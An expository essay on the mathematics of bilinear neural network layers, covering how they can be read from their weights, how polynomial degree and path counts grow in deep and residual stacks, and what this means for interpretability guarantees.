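# What a limit of degree two per layer guarantees about a deep bilinear network

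## What is a bilinear layer, and why can a single one be read from its weights?

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer whose only nonlinear operation is multiplication. It applies two different linear maps to a vector of numbers, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a third linear map to the products. A standard layer instead passes the output of one linear map through a fixed curve such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that language models of 500 million parameters need only about 4% more training batches to perform as well with bilinear layers. Each output of a bilinear layer is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, and ordinary algebra is enough to write that polynomial down, which makes it easier to find out what the network has learned.

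Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network as a set of understandable computations. They mostly run the network on a large dataset and look for patterns in its internal activity, so their explanations miss any behaviour that the data never triggers. An explanation derived from the weights alone would not have this limitation, and one exists for a single bilinear layer. But real networks stack many layers, and two bilinear layers in a row can already multiply four inputs together, so it is much less obvious how much of this advantage remains in a deep network.

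### From three matrices to one table of coefficients

In symbols the layer is D(Lx ⊙ Rx), where x is the input vector, L, R and D are weight matrices, and ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Each hidden unit h computes the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over pairs of inputs, and the coefficient of xⱼxₖ in output i is

Bᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ.

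These coefficients form a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices instead of a matrix's two. One index picks the output and the other two pick the inputs. Fixing the output index leaves a square matrix, which *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) calls an interaction matrix.

Take a layer with two inputs, one output and one hidden unit, and let L = (1, 3), R = (3, 1) and D = 1. It computes

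(x₁ + 3x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 10x₁x₂ + 3x₂².

The formula for B gives a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (9, 3). The 1 and the 9 both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output. Swapping L with R exchanges them without changing the function. Replacing both with their average, 5, removes this ambiguity and gives the symmetric matrix with rows (3, 5) and (5, 3).

The same thing works for any bilinear layer. Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part (in the example, the antisymmetric part has rows (0, −4) and (4, 0)). The antisymmetric part contributes zero for every input, because xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ are the same number and its opposite entries cancel. Averaging each output's matrix with its transpose gives the symmetrised tensor. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) points out that two layers with different L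 and R but the same symmetrised tensor compute the same quadratic polynomial. The converse also holds, because changing an entry of the symmetrised tensor changes a coefficient of the polynomial. The symmetrised tensor therefore determines the function, and L, R and D are one of many ways to store it.

All the terms so far multiply exactly two inputs. A layer like that gives the same output for x and for −x, and it has no way to express a plain dependence on x₁ or a fixed threshold. The usual remedy is a constant input, an extra entry that always equals 1. With a weight of 1 on it in both L and R, the example becomes

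(1 + x₁ + 3x₂)(1 + 3x₁ + x₂) = 1 + 4x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₁² + 10x₁x₂ + 3x₂²,

and its symmetric matrix has rows (1, 2, 2), (2, 3, 5) and (2, 5, 3). Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, explain how to read such a matrix. Diagonal entries weight an input multiplied by itself. Off-diagonal entries act as gates, in which one input scales the effect of another. The first row and column belong to the constant, so they hold the linear terms (each split into two halves) and, in the corner, the fixed offset. Pearce and colleagues left the constant out of most of their models and saw no loss of performance. They also report that training often fails to use it, and settles on some quadratic regularity in the data where a learned constant would have been simpler.

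### Eigenvectors of an output direction

Layers in practice have hundreds of outputs, and the quantity of interest is usually a weighted combination of them, such as a classifier's score for the digit 3. Call the vector of those weights u. The same weighted sum of the interaction matrices gives one symmetric matrix Q, and the score equals xᵀQx. A symmetric matrix always has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, so one can rewrite the score as

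xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)².

In the two-input example without the constant, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 8 and −2, and the polynomial becomes 4(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)², which has no cross term. Each eigenvector is a pattern that contributes separately, in proportion to the square of its dot product with the input, and its eigenvalue sets the sign and weight of the contribution. For an image model, one can display each pattern as a picture. Keeping only the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives the best rank-k approximation to Q.

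Because of the square, an input that matches a pattern scores the same as one that matches its negative, while an input that overlaps with both the positive and the negative regions scores near zero. Pearce and colleagues compare this to the logical operation XOR (one or the other but not both). A single eigenvector can therefore stand for two different things. The method also needs someone to supply the output direction u. Without one, a singular value decomposition of the whole tensor, flattened into a matrix, yields output directions, but on handwritten digits these were no easier to interpret than the digit scores themselves.

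### What a ReLU layer lacks

ReLU is not a polynomial of any degree, because a polynomial that is zero along a whole half-line is zero everywhere. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) writes a ReLU layer as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where the mask m(x) holds a 1 for each hidden unit whose value in Wx is positive and a 0 for the others. The only general way to find the mask is to compute Wx and look at the signs, so any explanation of the mask presupposes the computation it was meant to explain. A bilinear layer replaces the mask with Lx, which is linear in the input. If the input is a sum of features, meaning directions in the network's internal space that each stand for something recognisable, then the layer's output is a sum over pairs of features, and one can study each pair separately. Sharkey calls this "additively pairwise nonlinear". He calls standard layers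 "fully nonlinear", because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once.

A quadratic can still come close to a ReLU layer. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived the best-fitting polynomial for a network with one hidden layer, assuming the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. They measured this on synthetic inputs drawn from a Gaussian mixture that imitates MNIST, and a different input distribution would give a different best quadratic. A bilinear layer needs no fitting because it is already quadratic.

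The gated layers in most deployed language models are like ReLU layers in this respect. They have the same three matrices as a bilinear layer, but they apply a nonlinear function to one of the two factors. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that one can also stack these matrices into a third-order array, but the array doesn't represent an operation on inputs because its first index only labels which matrix is which.

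### Sharkey's proposal

Sharkey's 2023 note argues, without experiments, that bilinear layers suit interpretability. They were already known to perform well. An earlier framework for analysing transformers, the architecture behind current language models, covered only models made of attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. It left out the MLP layers, which transform the information at each position and hold about two thirds of the parameters, because nobody could write them in linear terms. With bilinear MLPs, Sharkey could write a whole one-layer transformer as a sum of separate pathways. This sum treats the attention patterns as fixed, because they contain a softmax, a normalising function that is not a polynomial. He left the two-layer and deeper cases to the reader as "lengthy exercises".

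Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons, perhaps exponentially more, in which case nobody will ever list them all. Sharkey speculated that we could instead understand a smaller set of primitive features and the rule for combining pairs of them into new ones, much as one can understand a program from its code without tracing every possible run. He said that only experiments could show whether this works.

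### What single layers turned out to contain

The first experiments used image classifiers with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear readout. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained such models on MNIST with 300 internal dimensions. The readout weights for each digit supply the direction u, which gives up to 300 eigenvectors per digit. Keeping only 10 per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

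In the longer paper that followed, Pearce and colleagues found top eigenvectors that look like a whole digit or one characteristic stroke. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they look like edge detectors in informative places, such as the gap between trouser legs. The top eigenvectors of same-sized models from separate training runs had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. The eigenvectors looked clean only when the models were trained with noise added to the images. Without the noise, they emphasized stray pixels near the border.

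Pictures that look right can mislead, so two further tests provide stronger evidence. The first used a puzzle with a known answer, in which a classifier's training labels depended on whether an image resembled a particular "1" or that image's photographic negative. Other researchers had already solved it on the original architecture, using the dataset and a hint. When the decomposition was applied to a bilinear model trained on the same task, it returned one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the required similarity. The constant input did matter in this task, because the model had to learn a threshold. In the second test, the team built image overlays from the eigenvectors, without training or forward passes. These overlays pushed the classifier towards a chosen wrong digit far more than shuffled versions did. For a model trained without noise, the team could build an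 overlay that targeted only the overfitted border pixels.

MNIST is an easy problem that linear models can solve, according to Dooms and colleagues, so a compact description of an MNIST classifier is not very surprising. Language is harder. Pearce and colleagues trained three transformers with bilinear MLPs: a 6-layer model with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories, and two models on web text, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 335 million. A layer in the middle of such a network has no digit scores to start from, so they took their directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express recorded activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

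Their featured example, which they say they cherry-picked, is an output feature in one MLP layer of the smallest model. It becomes active on negation words such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words when the context is negative. Its interaction matrix has large entries for pairs that combine a negation feature with a negative-sentiment feature, and near-zero entries for pairs of the same kind, so both kinds must be present, as in an AND gate. Two of the matrix's eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. This fits the AND-gate interpretation, because the product of two quantities a and b equals ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, so a layer that multiplies two quantities should have one positive and one negative eigenvalue of similar size. Predictions from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 over the inputs where the feature was active.

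For a broader sample, the team took one layer about two thirds of the way up each model. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of around 0.65 with a feature's activation, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features, again counting only inputs on which the feature was active. These figures depend heavily on the autoencoder's dictionary of features. When the team trained autoencoders on one layer of the largest model for up to sixteen times as long as the shortest run, the mean correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while reconstruction error barely changed. The simplicity therefore depends on both the layer and the features used to describe it.

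Each of the language results covers only one MLP layer. The transformers have up to 16 layers, but the analysis covers them one at a time, takes the features at each layer's input and output as given, and does not connect the weights of one layer to those of the next. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer MNIST model by using each eigenvector of the upper layer as an output direction for the lower one, but they warned that the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth.

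### Three things a guarantee could mean

The claim that bilinear networks have an interpretability guarantee can mean three different things. These meanings are easy to confuse because a single layer satisfies all of them.

Reading a bilinear layer from its weights can mean describing it exactly. The table of coefficients reproduces the layer's output on every input. The weights of a ReLU layer also determine its function exactly, but they do not split it into a finite sum of terms that one can examine individually.

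It can mean that the description involves only low-order interactions, so a reader never has to consider more than two inputs at once. A description can be exact without being low-order. For example, a polynomial whose terms each multiply eight inputs may be exact but hopeless to read. Conversely, the quadratic that Belrose and Rigg fit to a ReLU network is low-order but inexact.

Reading a layer from its weights can also mean checking its properties without data. In the two-input example, the eigenvalues are 8 and −2, so any input of length 1 produces an output between −2 and 8, and discarding the second eigenvector changes that output by at most 2. Similarly, Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could "plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs" from the weights that a proposed circuit leaves out. Their language-model results do not yet amount to such a check because, although the interaction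 weights are exact, the features used to interpret them came from autoencoders trained on data.

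## How fast does the degree grow when bilinear layers are stacked?

The first layer in a stack turns the inputs into quadratics. The second layer multiplies pairs of those quadratics, producing terms with four input factors, and the third multiplies pairs of the results, producing terms with eight. The degree (the largest number of input factors in any term) doubles with every layer, so L layers reach degree 2^L, which is 8 for three layers and 1,024 for ten. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, change which terms appear but do not raise the maximum degree.

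### Substituting one layer into the next

Take a layer with two inputs and two hidden units, which compute

a = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = x₁² − x₂² and b = 2x₁x₂.

A second layer with the same weights receives a and b in place of x₁ and x₂. Its first output is

a² − b² = (x₁² − x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = x₁⁴ − 6x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴.

Every term here multiplies exactly four inputs. This holds for any weights, because a layer without a constant input can only multiply terms of equal degree. Mathematicians call such a polynomial homogeneous. Multiplying all the inputs by c multiplies the output of an L-layer stack by c raised to the power 2^L, so doubling the brightness of an image would multiply every class score of a three-layer network by 256 without changing which class has the highest score.

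Dooms and colleagues regard this restriction as harmful to generalisation, because real-world problems often depend on terms of lower degree. Their remedy is the constant input. The stack is then homogeneous in the longer vector (1, x), and any factor equal to the constant drops out of the product. In a three-layer stack, a term that multiplies the constant five times and ordinary inputs three times is just a term of degree three. All degrees from 0 to 2^L become available in this way. For example, with one ordinary input z, a single hidden unit can compute 4z(1 − z) = 4z − 4z². An identical second layer turns this into

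16z − 80z² + 128z³ − 64z⁴,

which has terms of every degree from one to four. (The offset happens to be zero for these weights.)

The constant also lets a layer keep the degree unchanged. If R has nonzero weights only on the constant, the layer multiplies each linear combination by a fixed number and acts as a linear map. So 2^L is an upper limit on the degree, and a particular network's degree may be well below it.

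### A stack that uses its full degree

The smallest example that reaches the limit has one ordinary input, a constant and one hidden unit per layer. Each layer computes

(√2x − 1)(√2x + 1) = 2x² − 1,

which takes five weights: two in L, two in R and one in D. Feeding the output back into the same formula gives the following polynomials.

| Layers | Network polynomial | Zeros between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
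| 1 | 2x² − 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 128x⁸ − 256x⁶ + 160x⁴ − 32x² + 1 | 8 |

These are Chebyshev polynomials, which numerical analysts use to approximate other functions. If x = cos θ, the double-angle formula 2cos²θ − 1 = cos 2θ shows that each layer doubles the angle, so L layers compute cos(2^L θ). As x moves from 1 to −1, θ moves from 0 to π, and the output oscillates between 1 and −1, crossing zero 2^L times. Ten layers that share the same five weights produce 1,024 crossings.

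This also happens without a constant input. The two-input stack above has none, and for an input at angle θ on the unit circle, its first output after L layers is cos(2^L θ).

Every layer in this stack is the same short quadratic, but the whole stack is a high-degree polynomial, and dropping its high-degree terms does not give a good approximation. The polynomial reaches 1 and −1 alternately at 2^L + 1 points. Any approximation whose error is always less than 1 must have the same sign as the polynomial at each of these points, so it must cross zero at least 2^L times. A nonzero polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, so no polynomial of degree less than 2^L has a smaller worst-case error on this interval than the constant 0.

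Reading the terms one by one does not help much in understanding the function either, although the full list of coefficients describes it exactly. With three layers the output always lies between −1 and 1, but the coefficients run up to 256 in size. Near x = 1 the individual terms are hundreds of times larger than their sum, so the output depends on how they cancel.

### The same growth in ReLU networks

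Two ReLU layers can produce a tent function, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to ½, then falls linearly back to 0 as z goes from ½ to 1. In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) composed k of these tents. Each added tent squeezes two copies of the previous graph into the same interval, so the result is a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) teeth.

The ReLU network that produces the sawtooth and the bilinear network that produces the Chebyshev stack perform the same operation in different coordinates. Each Chebyshev layer doubles an angle θ between 0 and π. If 2θ exceeds π, it can be replaced by 2π − 2θ, which has the same cosine and lies in the original range. In the coordinate z = θ/π, this doubling and folding is exactly the tent map.

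Telgarsky used the sawtooth to show that depth can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed for a task. His task has 2^k evenly spaced points with alternating labels. When two piecewise linear functions are added, their numbers of pieces at most add, but when they are composed, the numbers can multiply. A ReLU network with l layers of m nodes therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces. With too few pieces, long runs of alternating points fall on the same side of the decision threshold, and the network mislabels at least a third of the points in each such run. A network with two nodes in each of 2k layers can label every point correctly, whereas a network with l layers needs more than 2^((k−3)/l − 1) nodes per layer to bring its error below one sixth. For k = 43, the deep network has 172 nodes in total, while a two-layer network would need more than half a million per layer.

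A year later, Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the argument to a broad class of operations that includes polynomials. One of his examples is the quadratic 4z(1 − z) from above, which becomes 2x² − 1 when the substitution x = 1 − 2z is applied to both the input and the output. Iterating either the tent or the quadratic k times gives a function that lies alternately below and above ½ on 2^k + 1 stretches of the interval. Telgarsky proved that any function with at most 2^k/4 such stretches approximates either iterate with an average error of at least 1/32 under a suitably chosen distribution of inputs. A stack limited to degree two per layer can therefore oscillate as fast as a ReLU network of comparable depth.

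These constructions need precisely tuned weights, though, as *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) points out for the sawtooth. The paper measures a network by a norm that reflects the size of its weights. By that measure, depth brings little or no benefit, because the norm needed for the sawtooth grows exponentially at any depth. If one shrinks the tent to less than half its height, further compositions add no oscillations and only flatten the function.

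The Chebyshev stack is just as easily disrupted. Halving D changes each layer to x² − ½. Two layers then compute x⁴ − x² − ¼, which lies between −½ and −¼ for every x between −1 and 1. Adding more layers keeps the output negative. The degree still doubles with each layer, but the function is nearly flat on this interval. The degree of a stack is therefore only an upper limit on how complicated its function can be.

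### More coefficients than anyone could store

With one input, a polynomial of degree 1,024 has at most 1,025 coefficients, which is inconvenient but manageable. With many inputs the numbers are of a different kind. A polynomial of degree at most n in d inputs has

C(d + n, n)

possible terms, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The formula counts the ways to distribute n factors among the d inputs and the constant.

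Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with 256 dimensions between the layers. Its nominal degree is 8, so each output has C(264, 8) coefficients as a polynomial in the 256 numbers that enter the first layer. This comes to about 5.3 × 10¹⁴. At four bytes each, the coefficients for a single digit score would fill about two petabytes. The three bilinear layers themselves hold just under 400,000 weights. (They have no separate D, which one can always multiply into the matrices of the next layer.)

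Nobody can write out a table of 5.3 × 10¹⁴ coefficients, so reading this network cannot start from that table, as it did for a single layer. However, the network's 400,000 weights cannot set that many coefficients independently, so it can express only a very small subset of the polynomials of degree 8. Whatever regularity those polynomials share is already present in the weights.

### Unfolding the stack into a tree

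A tensor network stores a large tensor as several small ones, together with instructions for which of their indices to multiply and sum over. Each connection between two small tensors is called a bond. We can turn a stack of L bilinear layers into such a network by working back from the last layer. That layer uses its input twice, once in each of its two linear maps, so we make two copies of everything below it and connect one copy to each map. The layer below also uses its input twice, so each copy splits again. After L steps, we have a binary tree with 2^L leaves, and every leaf receives the same input vector x.

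Dooms and colleagues describe the duplication of a vector as a cloning operator, which is the only nonlinear step in the stack. In the unfolded tree, all the copying happens at the bottom. Everything above the leaves is linear in each leaf separately, so the tools of linear algebra apply to it. Summing over all the bonds would produce one very large tensor with an index for each leaf and one for the output. This tensor contains every coefficient of the network polynomial.

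For three layers the tree has seven nodes, with one at the top, two below it and four at the bottom. All nodes in the same row are copies of the same layer, so three small tensors are enough to store the tree. The giant tensor of the SVHN network, written out in full, would have 257⁸ entries per output, about 1.9 × 10¹⁹. (This is more than the number of coefficients because the tensor lists x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ separately.) Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues express the saving in terms of the degree n, with memory falling from the order of dⁿ to the order of log n. Since n is 2^L, its logarithm to base 2 is the number of layers, so memory grows linearly with depth if the width stays the same. The copies also save computation, because a forward pass evaluates each row once instead of evaluating every node separately.

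This form stores all the coefficients, but not all of them are easy to look up. Consider the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃x₄ in a two-layer stack. The last layer can produce this term by multiplying a quadratic that contains x₁x₂ by one that contains x₃x₄, but it can also pair x₁ with x₃ or with x₄. The coefficient is the sum of all three contributions. A product of eight different inputs in a three-layer stack has 315 such arrangements, and a product of sixteen in a four-layer stack has more than 638 million. The tree stores the polynomial compactly and exactly, but a person who wants to understand the polynomial still needs some way to summarise it.

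### Why one flat list of products is usually too long

A single bilinear layer is a flat list of products, one per hidden unit. Rewriting a deep stack of L layers the same way, as a weighted sum of products that each multiply 2^L linear combinations of the original inputs, would leave no intermediate layers to explain. For a tensor, this form is a CP decomposition, and the smallest possible number of products is the CP rank.

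Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, worked out how long such a list has to be. They studied image classifiers that only add and multiply. The classifier divides an image into N patches, describes each patch by M numbers, and then combines neighbouring results in pairs, layer by layer, until one vector remains. Its coefficients form a tensor with the same tree structure as an unfolded bilinear stack with N leaves. Their theorem is that for almost all weights the CP rank is at least

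r^(N/2),

where r is the smaller of M and the number of channels in the first layer. "Almost all" has a precise meaning here: the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, so random weights from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. The theorem also holds if all the nodes in a row share their weights, as they do in a bilinear stack.

The proof turns the tensor into a matrix by using half of its indices for the rows and half for the columns. A single product becomes a matrix of rank one, so a list of Z products gives a matrix of rank at most Z. In the tree, joining two branches multiplies the ranks of their matrices, so the rank generally squares with each further layer, from r to r² to r⁴. With eight leaves and r = 256, the flat list needs at least 256⁴ products, about 4.3 billion, whereas three layers of that width have 768 hidden units. Cohen and colleagues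 also found that when only some of the layers are removed, the required size grows doubly exponentially with the number removed.

The theorem does not fully carry over to bilinear stacks. In the image classifier, each leaf receives a different patch, so every entry of the tensor affects the output. In a bilinear stack, all leaves receive the same x, so the function depends only on the tensor averaged over all orderings of its input slots, as with a single layer. The theorem bounds the rank of the tensor before this averaging, so a different tensor with lower rank could compute the same polynomial.

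Chebyshev stacks are an extreme case. The three-layer stack has degree eight and eight real roots, so it is a constant times eight linear factors, which makes it a flat list with one entry. With L layers, that entry has 2^L factors, so the formula is long for a deep stack. Complexity theorists suspect that no short flat formula exists. *Fewnomial Systems with Many Roots, and an Adelic Tau Conjecture* (2010) describes well-known polynomials that take on the order of n steps to compute and have 2^n real roots, and notes that all known families like this have a very specific recursive form. *Shallow Circuits with High-Powered Inputs* (2010) conjectures that a flat sum of products of polynomials with few terms cannot have so many real roots relative to its size.

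With more inputs, a flat list can be long even after the averaging. A two-layer stack computes (x₁² + … + x₂₅₆²)² with 257 hidden units, of which 256 square the inputs and one squares the sum of those squares. Second derivatives give a lower bound on the number of products a flat list needs. Each second derivative of a product of four linear factors is a linear combination of the six products that keep two of the factors, so each entry in the list supplies at most six independent quadratics. The second derivatives of the function are 8xᵢxⱼ for two different inputs and 4(x₁² + … + x₂₅₆²) + 8xᵢ² for the same input twice. Their linear combinations include every quadratic in 256 variables, a space of 32,896 dimensions. The list therefore needs at least 32,896/6 products, which rounds up to 5,483.

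A short list could still be approximately right. Cohen and colleagues proved that a list below their bound cannot come arbitrarily close to the deep network's function, but the remaining error could be small enough to ignore. Trained weights are also not random draws, and training may tend to produce the rare cases with low rank. The theorem does rule out a general method for flattening every stack exactly into a reasonably short list. This is why methods such as ODT, which ranks the directions at each bond by their weight in the whole tensor, keep the layers in place and simplify the connections between them.

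### A design that seeks high degree

Some researchers want the high-order products. *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* (Nie, 2025) promotes an image-recognition architecture for its ability to capture products of 2^L features with L blocks. Each block multiplies two linear branches element by element and adds its input back through a shortcut. The three versions have 34, 44 and 56 blocks, with between 7 and 36 million parameters. The nominal degree is about 17 billion for the smallest version and about 7 × 10¹⁶ for the largest, which far exceeds its parameter count. Nie reports that the architecture outperforms earlier polynomial and multilinear networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

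Nie describes the outputs as homogeneous polynomials of degree 2^L. Because of the shortcuts, this is correct only if the feature vector includes a constant entry. Otherwise, the outputs also contain terms of lower degree. Unfolding the network into a tree also requires leaving out layer normalisation, which is not a polynomial operation because it rescales a layer's values by statistics computed from those same values. Nie's variant with layer normalisation performs better and trains faster, but it is no longer a polynomial. The accuracy results do not establish that the products of very high order matter, because a network with this nominal degree could rely mostly on terms of much lower degree.

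## What do residual connections do to the terms of the polynomial?

Without a constant input, a plain stack of L bilinear layers produces only terms of degree 2^L. With residual connections, each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later layers take the whole sum as input instead of only the previous layer's output. The network polynomial can then contain terms of every degree from 1 to 2^L. If each layer adds little enough to the stream, the low-degree terms dominate. However, the number of terms grows far faster than the number of layers. Terms from different layers can also cancel, so an interaction that is strong in one layer's weights may be missing from the network as a whole.

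### Two layers, multiplied out

Write B(u, v) for the result of putting the vectors u and v into the two input slots of a layer's symmetrised tensor. Swapping u and v makes no difference, and the layer's ordinary output is B(x, x). After the first layer, the stream holds x + B₁(x, x). The second layer multiplies this sum by itself and adds the result to the stream. The brackets multiply out as they do for the square of a sum of two numbers:

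| Degree | Part of the network polynomial |
|---|---|
| 1 | x |
| 2 | B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) |
| 3 | 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) |
| 4 | B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) |

The linear part is the input itself, which the residual connections carry past both layers. The quadratic part is what the two layers would add if each read only the original input. In the cubic part, the second layer multiplies the original input by a product the first layer formed. This part has a factor of 2 because these two vectors can fill the second layer's two input slots in either order. Without the residual connections, only the quartic part would remain.

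The cubic part needs the residual connection because the second layer forms it by multiplying a vector of degree one by a vector of degree two. In a plain stack, the first layer outputs only vectors of degree two. A constant input can also provide the vector of degree one, but then the first layer has to use some of its hidden units to copy x, which a residual connection does without any weights.

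Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, use this property in a small transformer that must infer a quadratic function from examples in its prompt. They pad each input with zeros. The bilinear layer writes products of inputs into the padded entries, and the residual connection keeps the original inputs. The stream then holds both linear and quadratic terms, so the next attention layer only has to fit a linear combination of them. Holding every term up to degree two for 100 inputs takes 5,151 entries, so the width of the stream limits what one layer can do. Sun and colleagues show that a deeper model can avoid this limit by spreading the products over several layers.

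Other residual networks have a similar expansion. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each layer's output by a number λ and sort the terms by powers of λ. Their second-order terms apply the derivative of a later layer to the output of an earlier one. For a bilinear layer, the derivative of B₂(x, x) in the direction v is 2B₂(x, v), so these terms are exactly the cubic part in the table. The bilinear expansion is finite and exact because a bilinear layer has no nonzero derivatives beyond the second. For general layers, the series is infinite, and each further order involves higher derivatives, which makes the terms much harder to interpret.

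Deployed transformers do not have this advantage. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) expands them using truncated Taylor series, which leave a remainder. Adding terms to the series need not shrink the remainder, so the paper presents the method as a way to rewrite a network, not as an approximation. In the paper's experiments, the expanded terms could still come close to the original output.

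### Interactions that cancel

With a single input, the two layers add ax² and by², where y is the stream after the first layer. The whole network computes

x + (a + b)x² + 2abx³ + a²bx⁴.

When a = 1 and b = −1, the result is x − 2x³ − x⁴, which has no quadratic term. Someone reading each layer separately would find an x² interaction of strength 1 in the first and −1 in the second, but these cancel in the network polynomial. Neither layer on its own contains the cubic and quartic terms that appear in the result.

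With any number of inputs and layers, the quadratic part of the network is the sum of all the layers' tensors, so it vanishes whenever they add up to zero. Trained networks may do something similar. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports hints that some neurons and attention heads in ordinary transformers clear information from the residual stream by reading it and adding its negative. In the bilinear example, cubic and quartic terms remain after the quadratic term cancels, because the second layer reads the stream while x² is still in it.

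The example also shows why the amount a layer adds to the stream is a poor measure of its effect. At x = 1, the first layer adds 1, which brings the stream to 2, and the second layer then subtracts 4, so the output is −2. Without the first layer, the second would subtract only 1 and the output would be 0. The first layer therefore lowers the output by 2, even though it adds 1 to the stream. Removing only the second layer would give an output of 2, so its effect is −4. The two effects sum to −6, but the layers together change the input by only −3. The sum counts the cubic and quartic terms, which total −3, twice, because removing either layer removes them.

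Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, makes this argument about transformers in general. The stream at any point is the sum of what the earlier layers wrote, but adding a vector to it partway through the network changes what the later layers read and therefore what they write. Hewitt also points out that a network without residual connections can be described as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others. The additive form alone therefore guarantees nothing about how a change will spread. Methods that edit the stream by adding vectors often work anyway, but Hewitt argues that they have to be justified by experiments, not by the architecture.

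This argument also applies to a bilinear layer, but the change is easy to calculate. Adding v to the stream x just before the layer changes the layer's output by 2B(x, v) + B(v, v). The second term depends only on the weights and v, but the first also depends on x, so the same edit can have opposite effects on two inputs. The paths in the expansion add up exactly, but they share weights. In the two-layer table, B₁ occurs in three of the five terms, so editing it changes all three.

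### Counting the paths

A path is one term of the expanded network, specified by the layers it uses and how their outputs are multiplied. If the stream contains N paths, the next layer keeps all of them and adds one for every ordered pair, so N becomes N + N². If we start from the single path x, we get the following numbers of paths.

| Layers | Paths | Different terms | Paths if every layer were linear |
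|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 230 | 16 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 26,795 | 32 |

The third column counts paths as the same if they differ only in which slot receives which vector, as with the two copies of the cubic term above. This greatly reduces the count at five layers, but the count still grows very quickly with depth. With a sixth layer, there are more than ten trillion paths before merging.

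Most of these paths have intermediate degrees. A three-layer network has 42 paths: 1 of degree one, 3 of degree two, 6 of degree three, 9 of degree four, 10 of degree five, 8 of degree six, 4 of degree seven and 1 of degree eight.

The final column is much smaller because a path through linear layers has only one choice at each layer, which is to go through it or skip it. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of expansion in the attention-only framework that Sharkey later extended to bilinear MLPs. Each attention layer consists of several heads, and a head's attention pattern determines how much information it takes from each position in the text. If one records these patterns on a first run and holds them fixed, every head becomes a linear map. Writing H₁ and H₂ for the combined heads of two layers, and I for the residual connection, the network is

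(I + H₂)(I + H₁) = I + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁.

The first term is the direct path from the current word to the prediction, and it can only express which words tend to follow which. The next two contain the effects of single heads. The last contains "virtual attention heads", in which one head moves information that another has already moved. With 12 heads in each layer, the expansion has 1 direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues could study these terms separately, and they found that the virtual heads mattered little in their small two-layer model.

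But the expansion works only because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. An earlier head can change where a later head attends, and the same paper's best-known finding, induction heads, depends on this. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. To explain them, the team had to separately expand the scores that determine the attention patterns. A stack of bilinear layers doesn't need this step because its expansion holds for every input without fixing anything, though it has many more terms.

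Residual connections also add terms in architectures that combine bilinear layers with attention. In the one-layer transformer that Sharkey expanded, each input of the bilinear MLP can come directly from the word embedding or through an attention head. This gives four groups of products: embedding with embedding, head with embedding, embedding with head, and head with head. With 12 heads, there are 13 routes into each input and therefore 169 products. The 13 routes that skip the MLP bring the total to 182 terms. A second such layer would raise it to about 5.6 million, even with fixed attention patterns.

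Making attention polynomial too avoids the need to fix the patterns. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe a bilinear attention layer of degree five. By the same counting rule, such a layer turns N paths into N + N⁵, so a single path becomes 2 after one layer, 34 after two, and more than 45 million after three.

### Small layer outputs favour low degrees

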